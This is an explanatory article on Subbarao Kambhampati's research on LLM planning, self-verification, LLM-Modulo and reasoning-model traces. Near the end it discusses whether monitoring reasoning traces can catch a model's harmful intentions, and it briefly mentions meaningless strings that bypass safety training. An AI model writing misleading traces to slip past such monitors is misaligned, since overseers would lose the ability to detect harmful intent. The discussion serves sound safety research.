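Some researchers accepted that LLMs make mistakes but expected them to find and correct their own errors, because for many problems checking an answer is easier than finding one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this expectation on GPT-4 with tasks whose answers a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, the model uses arithmetic to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, it assigns colors to points so that no two connected points have the same color. The planning tasks were Blocksworld and its renamed version.

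The researchers had GPT-4 propose an answer, then used a separate prompt to have it judge that answer and explain any error. If it found one, it received the full history of attempts and criticisms and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, an outside verifier judged the answer instead, and its feedback gave either only whether the answer was right or also the first error. Finally, the researchers removed the criticism and repeated the original question until the verifier accepted an answer. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100.

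| Task | First answer | GPT-4 as its own critic | Verifier: right or wrong | Verifier: first error | Same question up to 15 times, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Renamed Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-criticism lowered GPT-4's score on every task except ordinary Blocksworld, where it helped. Scores fell mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and then produced wrong ones. In a separate check, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and 100 of 103 correct plans for renamed problems, but only 24 of 155 correct plans for ordinary Blocksworld. The improvement in ordinary Blocksworld is an exception to the group's broader claim that LLMs cannot improve their plans by criticizing them.

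An outside verifier raised every score, but the design explains part of that gain. A verifier that never rejects a correct answer cannot lower a score, and each further attempt is another chance to succeed. Extra attempts did little without a verifier. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers, the scores stayed close to those for the first answer.

On most tasks, repeating the question worked about as well as explaining what was wrong, which led the researchers to regard the LLM mainly as a source of ideas. In Blocksworld, again an exception, naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87. GPT-4 apparently could use specific criticism when the problem was described in familiar words.

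### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati attributes these results to LLMs retrieving answers instead of working them out. A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas an LLM builds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) calls this "approximate retrieval". Because the model mixes pieces of many remembered texts, it can produce something new, but also something false.

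Kambhampati compared testing LLMs to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear the question had to think, but later ones could have learned the answer from a list of interview questions, so an interviewer can no longer tell from a correct answer whether the candidate worked it out. An LLM has trained on far more text than any such list, so its success on a familiar problem is weak evidence of reasoning. Renaming the actions and objects in a problem makes a remembered answer harder to retrieve without changing the reasoning required.

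Kambhampati gave other reasons why people might overestimate LLMs. Someone who keeps telling a model to try again until its answer looks right may be supplying the knowledge that the model lacks. He compared this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. People also confuse general knowledge about planning with a plan that someone can carry out. An LLM can list what a wedding usually involves, but a usable plan must also prevent one arrangement from interfering with another, and such interference is most of the difficulty in Blocksworld.

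If language models rely on retrieval, their performance should collapse when the wording becomes unfamiliar, and in 2023 it did. Other parts of the theory are harder to test. Kambhampati's group fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, after which it solved 122 of the 600 test problems. He allowed that more training might improve a model's guesses, but he would count this as better retrieval, so no score on familiar wording could prove him wrong. The drop after renaming could also occur in a system that applies rules when the words are familiar but loses track of them when they are not, as a person might.

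### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati still saw a role for LLMs in planning. In 2024 he and his group proposed LLM-Modulo, a design in which an LLM suggests plans and other programs check whether they are correct. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) presented the design as a middle course between trusting LLMs to plan alone and using them only to translate problems for conventional planners.

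The LLM proposes a plan, and verifiers, or "critics", each check one aspect of it, such as whether every action is possible or whether a trip stays within budget. If any critic finds a problem, a controller combines the problems found into a new prompt and the LLM proposes another plan. This repeats until a plan passes every critic responsible for correctness or the allowed number of attempts runs out. Other critics can judge style or preferences, and LLMs may fill this role because the guarantee of correctness does not depend on it.

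For the three-block tower, the LLM might first propose putting A on B. The verifier reports that this covers B, so the LLM tries the opposite order, which the verifier accepts.

Valmeekam and colleagues had already tested the basic loop with GPT-4 and VAL, a standard program for checking plans, on 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed. Given VAL's feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of them (82 percent) within 15 rounds, averaging fewer than four rounds per success. If those 50 were typical of GPT-4's failures, the loop would solve about 88 percent of the full set, close to the 87 out of 100 in the self-checking experiments.

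The same loop solved only 5 of 50 renamed problems. A reliable verifier prevents the loop from returning a plan that is wrong according to the verifier's model, but it cannot make the LLM propose a correct one.

A wrong plan can still be a useful starting point. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's Blocksworld plans to LPG, a planner that repairs flawed plans. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps to reach a correct plan, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty one. When the names in the problems were changed, GPT-4's plans did not reduce LPG's search. Valmeekam and colleagues noted that the method resembled older planners that adapted plans from a stored library, including the one in Kambhampati's dissertation. Here the LLM replaces the library, but nobody has checked its plans in advance.

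In LLM-Modulo, LLMs also help draft the action descriptions that the critics use, and human experts then correct the drafts. This could reduce the labor that had led Kambhampati to study planning with incomplete models. In 2021 he had complained that AI researchers were neglecting explicit knowledge, and he also saw this approach as a way to bring it back. People help set up the planning model and clarify the problem, but they stay out of the repeated prompting, where they might steer the LLM toward the answer.

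Kambhampati and his coauthors acknowledged that a conventional planner is far more efficient when it can solve the problem by itself. They intended LLM-Modulo for problems that are hard to describe fully in a planner's language. For travel planning, they wrote critics for budgets and for common-sense requirements such as a variety of attractions. They reported about six times the success rate of earlier methods, although the best of these had succeeded only 0.7 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT.

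### Objections to the renamed problems

The main objection to the renaming test is that people would find the disguised problems hard too. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed the group's results as evidence that LLMs might be incapable of general reasoning. A commenter replied that the renamed problems would be much harder for humans too. Someone who has to remember that attacking an object requires "harmony" can't picture the situation and may make mistakes even while reasoning. The group's study of 50 people used only the original names, so it does not show how much renaming would have lowered their scores.

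Stechly and colleagues answered that defenders of LLMs applied a double standard, calling a model a general reasoner that could solve unseen problems when it did well, but saying that an untrained person would also fail or that the prompt was poor when it did badly. They joked that people recognize a good prompt mainly by its positive result. The renamed problems are a fair test of a claim to general reasoning because they state every rule needed to solve them. But the reply does not show that a model that fails them was merely retrieving answers to the ordinary problems. The missing human comparison would help show whether it was.

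The wording of a prompt can lower a score even when the names in the problem stay the same. When the group wrote the problems in a formal planning language but kept the original names, GPT-4's score without an example fell from 210 to 106. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a single attempt at each of the 600 test problems, no prompt raised its score above 36 percent with the original names or 9 percent with the new ones, but none of these prompts contained more than one solved example. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Bohnet, Nova and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied prompts with many examples and found that further training on optimal plans improved performance.

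Such training does not necessarily carry over to problems with renamed terms. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes an LLM that was trained to produce plans but solved none of the renamed Blocksworld problems. It tended to write the original Blocksworld actions instead of the new vocabulary, as one would expect from retrieval.

The earlier models might also have been too small or too early. In 2024, the group tested newer LLMs on the same 600 problems. Without being shown an example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 356 with the original names, far more than GPT-4, but none when the names were replaced with unrelated words. GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMA 3 70B also solved none of the renamed problems. This strengthened Kambhampati's case, since progress on the ordinary problems had not carried over to the renamed ones. But later that year, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported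 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview had solved 52.8 percent of the renamed problems, which weakened that support.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) later isolated the effect of names more carefully in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They gave the LLM Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 small Blocksworld problems several times, replacing more of the names with meaningless ones each time. The model solved 67.5 percent with the original names and 40 percent with all of them replaced. The sample is small, but the drop supports Kambhampati's claim that LLMs depend on familiar words. The model's 40 percent success rate with meaningless names is harder to explain as retrieval, because the prompts contained no solved examples and the names gave no clue to what the actions did.

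## Reasoning models and his role as a public skeptic since late 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to write a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before its answer. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described the methods behind its own model, R1. During this training the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check. The program checks only the final answer, and the training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that ended in a correct answer.

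Kambhampati saw a resemblance between reasoning models and LLM-Modulo, his design in which outside verifiers check an LLM's plans. A reasoning model uses the verifier during training, so nobody has to run it when a user asks a question, but the answer is then not guaranteed to be correct.

### o1 on PlanBench

Within a week of o1-preview's release, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported its results on PlanBench, their group's planning test, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* The model solved 587 of the 600 Blocksworld problems, or 97.8 percent, while the best ordinary LLM tested, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 percent. When unrelated words replaced the names in the problems, o1-preview solved 52.8 percent, where ordinary LLMs had solved very few. When random strings replaced the names, it solved 37.3 percent.

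Valmeekam and his coauthors called o1's performance "a quantum improvement" and wrote that it seemed to be an "approximate reasoner", whereas they considered earlier models approximate retrievers. But on 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6 percent, mostly those with shorter solutions. On 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognized 27 as impossible, gave an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full but incorrect plan for the other 54. When random strings replaced the ordinary words in the problems, it recognized only 16 percent of the impossible ones and declared 11.5 percent of the solvable ones impossible.

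Cost became a new concern with o1-preview, which cost $42.12 to run on 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. It took about 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld problem, while Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. A month later, in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the group proposed using o1 inside LLM-Modulo as a better but still fallible source of plans. Adding the outside verifiers raised its accuracy and restored the guarantee that accepted plans are correct.

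### Catching up with conventional planners

Planning researchers outside Kambhampati's group then set much harder problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of their Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, whereas PlanBench's main set has at most five. The LLMs received formal descriptions of the tasks and had no access to tools, while the conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. The program VAL checked every plan.

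The paper's first version, titled "The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models", found that GPT-5 performed about as well as LAMA, a common baseline planner. A 2026 revision added newer models. The table shows the number of tasks solved.

| Program | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
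| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was being compared with some of the best planners available. Renaming still reduced the number of tasks solved by every LLM that could solve any, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by less than 6 percent. Corrêa and colleagues also checked whether Gemini was recognizing familiar domains behind the random strings. It often identified four of them in its traces, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. In the four domains it never identified in its traces, it solved 134 tasks with random strings and 141 with the original names.

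These results supersede the claim in the title of the group's 2022 paper, that LLMs still can't plan, and the similar claim in its 2024 paper on LLM-Modulo. They also supersede the finding that performance collapses when the names change, which had been Kambhampati's best evidence for approximate retrieval. His points about computing requirements and guarantees have held up better. The planners typically needed seconds on a single processor core, while R1 alone requires more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Gemini's plans still needed VAL to confirm them, and its results were uneven. In Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

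Other work from 2026 found persistent weaknesses, but in less capable models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks described in ordinary language. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When the models acted step by step, and one impossible action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40 percent. They recognized impossible goals less than 10 percent of the time, the same weakness that Kambhampati's group had found in o1-preview. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was small and already old, so the study is poor evidence about the strongest models.

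*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied open models with up to 27 billion parameters. With larger size and longer reasoning traces, the models got better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but improved little at judging which facts can ever become true. The planning graphs in Kambhampati's earlier work help to answer that last question.

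### Mazes with the wrong traces

As the scores rose, Kambhampati paid more attention to how people explained them. Reasoning traces often resemble a person's rough notes, with phrases such as "hmm" and "wait a minute", and DeepSeek presented an "aha" in one of R1's traces as a moment of insight. But R1 writes pages of loose prose even for small problems, and its steps are hard to check. For *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models on a task in which a program could check every line of a trace.

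The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The training examples came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that ranks each cell n by f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the number of steps taken from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell reached in 4 steps that is 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal gets 4 + 5 = 9. A\* keeps a list of waiting cells. It repeatedly picks the one with the lowest total, closes it and adds its free neighbors to the list, until it closes the goal. A trace records each of these operations with the cell's position and its g and h values. The checking program replays the trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall, closes a cell that was not waiting, or yields a different path from the model's answer.

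The researchers trained each model from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They gave some models a correct trace before each solution, and others an A\* trace from a different maze before the correct solution. They trained another model on solutions alone. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which each model found a valid path, whether or not it was the shortest.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Same kind of maze | Cave-like mazes |
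|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Training on traces helped a great deal, but for models trained on mazes without loops, it made little difference whether the traces matched their mazes or were swapped in from other mazes. On mazes with randomly placed walls, swapped traces worked much better than matching ones. None of the models trained on swapped traces wrote a valid trace before a correct answer. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy dipped and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They suggested that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than its meaning.

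The case is less clear for models trained on correct traces. On familiar mazes without loops, 97.7 percent of their correct paths followed a valid trace, a close connection by most standards. In a separate test with less training data, the share fell from 87.9 percent on mazes as difficult as those in training to 51.8 percent on the hardest ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers as DeepSeek had done. Accuracy rose from 83.3 to 99.5 percent for the model with swapped traces and no loops. For the model with correct traces and random walls, accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. The corresponding share for the model without loops stayed near 98 percent.

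Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty on problems unlike the training data. The model trained on mazes without loops almost always produced longer traces for mazes of that kind that took A\* longer to solve, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02.

The experiment shows that a trace can improve answers without describing how to reach them, but it doesn't show that the traces of large reasoning models are meaningless. Swapped traces still contain general information about mazes, and writing any trace gives a model more computation before it answers. These models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, though the group found largely similar results when it trained a larger existing model, Qwen3 8B. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), researchers at New York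 University found in 2024 that even strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace.

A trace can also help a model reach its answer without being readable. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the trace as a store of intermediate results, which the model needs because its computation otherwise starts over with each new word. On this view, the results need not be stored in the words' ordinary meanings, so a reader could misinterpret a trace that was essential to the answer.

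### Relying on traces

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) made the general case against treating these traces as reasoning. They recommended the neutral term "intermediate tokens", tokens being the pieces of text that an LLM processes. They argued that training usually rewards only the answer, so the trace doesn't have to be correct. They also argued that when a model writes "aha", the only change is one more word in the text it continues from, whereas a person says it because something has changed in their mind.

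They offered an alternative explanation, which they called speculative. For a task T, there may be some additional text PA that makes the LLM more likely to solve it:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Sol(y, T) means that y solves task T. On this account, a reasoning model has learned to write its own prompt augmentation (PA), which need not make sense to a person. People trying to bypass safety training have found that meaningless-looking strings can change an LLM's behavior. DeepSeek's experience is also consistent with this account. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and its accuracy fell when the company trained it to write more readable ones.

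Readable traces can mislead the people who use them. In an experiment described by Kambhampati and colleagues, people who could not check a model's answers themselves saw them either alone or with a trace or a summary of one. The traces and summaries made them more willing to accept answers, including wrong ones. In another of the group's studies, R1's long traces were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret. The group concluded that trust should come from checking the solution.

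The disagreement matters for AI safety because some researchers want to monitor traces for signs that a model intends to do something harmful. Tomek Korbak and colleagues called this a "new and fragile opportunity" in 2025 and asked developers to preserve it. Kambhampati and colleagues advised against relying on such monitoring in safety-critical settings and preferred independent checks of a model's decisions. They made an exception for commands that a model sends to other programs, because those programs can carry out a command only if it has a definite meaning.

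A monitor can still be useful even if traces are only sometimes accurate. If models often write down a harmful intention before acting on it, reading the traces will catch some of these cases, although a harmless-looking trace doesn't prove that the model has no harmful intention. Kambhampati and colleagues accepted that traces may sometimes be interpretable, but thought this interpretability could be accidental and might fade with more training on answers alone. Their own remedy is also limited, because many decisions have no verifier comparable to VAL.

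The same doubt applies to part of the evidence on planning. Corrêa and colleagues used Gemini's traces to decide which domains it had recognized, but Kambhampati and colleagues say Google shows users only summaries of these traces. Gemini's total score with random strings does not depend on the traces or the summaries.

### Harangues, lectures and a new verb

Kambhampati argues about these matters almost as they happen, posting on X as @rao2z and on Bluesky, where Kambhampati (2025) calls his longer arguments "Sunday harangues". He counted sixteen for 2024. In March 2025 he wondered whether large reasoning models should be called "Large Mumbling Models", and in another post he compared their traces to Rorschach inkblots, in which people see what they expect. He made the same comparison to The Washington Post when it covered R1. He also posts research news, such as R1's PlanBench results in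 January 2025, and links to lectures that give his arguments at length.

His talks cover similar topics. A three-part series in June 2025 went from the limitations of ordinary LLMs to a critique of how companies train reasoning models. In July 2026 he gave an invited talk, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*, at a workshop on planning with language models.

"The Illusion of Thinking", a paper by Apple researchers, reported that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi became large enough. The investor Josh Wolfe joked that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd" LLMs, after the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus. In June 2025, Marcus replied in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that the paper had also "Subbarao (Rao) Kambhampati'd" them, and credited Kambhampati with perhaps the first demonstration of such failures in a reasoning model.

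The two critics drew different conclusions. Marcus wrote that anyone who saw LLMs as a direct route to transformative general intelligence was fooling themselves. Kambhampati told him in a message that the failure to learn an algorithm reliably was "not a complete deal killer". He thought that reasoning models learned to approximate an algorithm's steps over increasing lengths, and that this would be good enough for some purposes.

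### The dispute with OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck

In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Asked about the result, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine, "We are in wondrous times." He also objected to his reputation: "I'm not negative. I just sound negative because everybody else is way too positive."

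Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the opposing case in the same article. He put the word "scientific" in "big, big air quotes" when he described the critical papers of the previous summer. He said Apple's results were wrong because they reflected a training quirk in models that were now obsolete. According to Bubeck, models from GPT-5.5 onward did not have the problem, and he suggested that researchers repeat the tests. He said the unit distance proof had not needed Lean, a program that checks proofs, because the model was "reasoning like a human would", and humans don't use Lean when they reason. He added that doubters could read the chain of thought OpenAI had released. He considered it more productive to discuss what the models could do than to explain why each success didn't count.

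Bubeck's point about obsolete models is strong when applied to capabilities. Planning scores rose so quickly that the failures of 2023, and even those of o1-preview, were poor evidence of what the best models of 2026 could do. His point is weaker as a defense of traces. Quanta noted that OpenAI had released a summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Outsiders therefore could not compare the original trace with the proof. And a model that finds a proof without Lean did not need an outside checker during its search, but mathematicians still have to check the proof before they accept it.

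Kambhampati separates the models' results from the explanations for them. He accepted that the models could solve such problems, but objected when researchers justified claims about their abilities by saying the claims might eventually come true. "That's not science. That is investment," he told Quanta. He attributed part of AI's recent success to conventional software that guides models and checks their work, but was more interested in models that work alone. He hypothesized that their traces help them retrieve and combine remembered patterns of reasoning, much as someone might mumble to jog their memory.

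His explanation that LLMs rely on approximate retrieval has become harder to test as it has grown to cover more successes. In 2024 his group described o1 as fundamentally different from earlier LLMs. In 2026 he said that reasoning models were LLMs with more specific training and "no extra magic", and that they still relied on approximate retrieval, which he now placed between pattern matching and reasoning. If reasoning models are a new kind of system, his claim that LLMs can't plan may be true of the older kind. If they are not, approximate retrieval is compatible with solving hard planning problems written with meaningless names and with answering an open mathematical question, and the term can no longer be used to predict what a model will be unable to do.

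An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. On December 2, Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Such checks establish that a proof is correct without any account of how the model found it.

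### Extinction risk and superintelligence

The public record contains little about Kambhampati's views on extinction risk or superintelligence since 2022. He discussed safety on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, and Audible's description of the episode, *Reasoning Models and Planning*, lists segments titled "Safety: Hinton, Bengio, LeCun" and "Existential risk vs real safety work". The description also mentions a distinction between existential risk and the safety of AI agents, but it does not give his position or show whether he still regards superintelligence as a distraction, as he called it in 2017. His advice about monitoring traces concerns how to check a model's decisions and does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.
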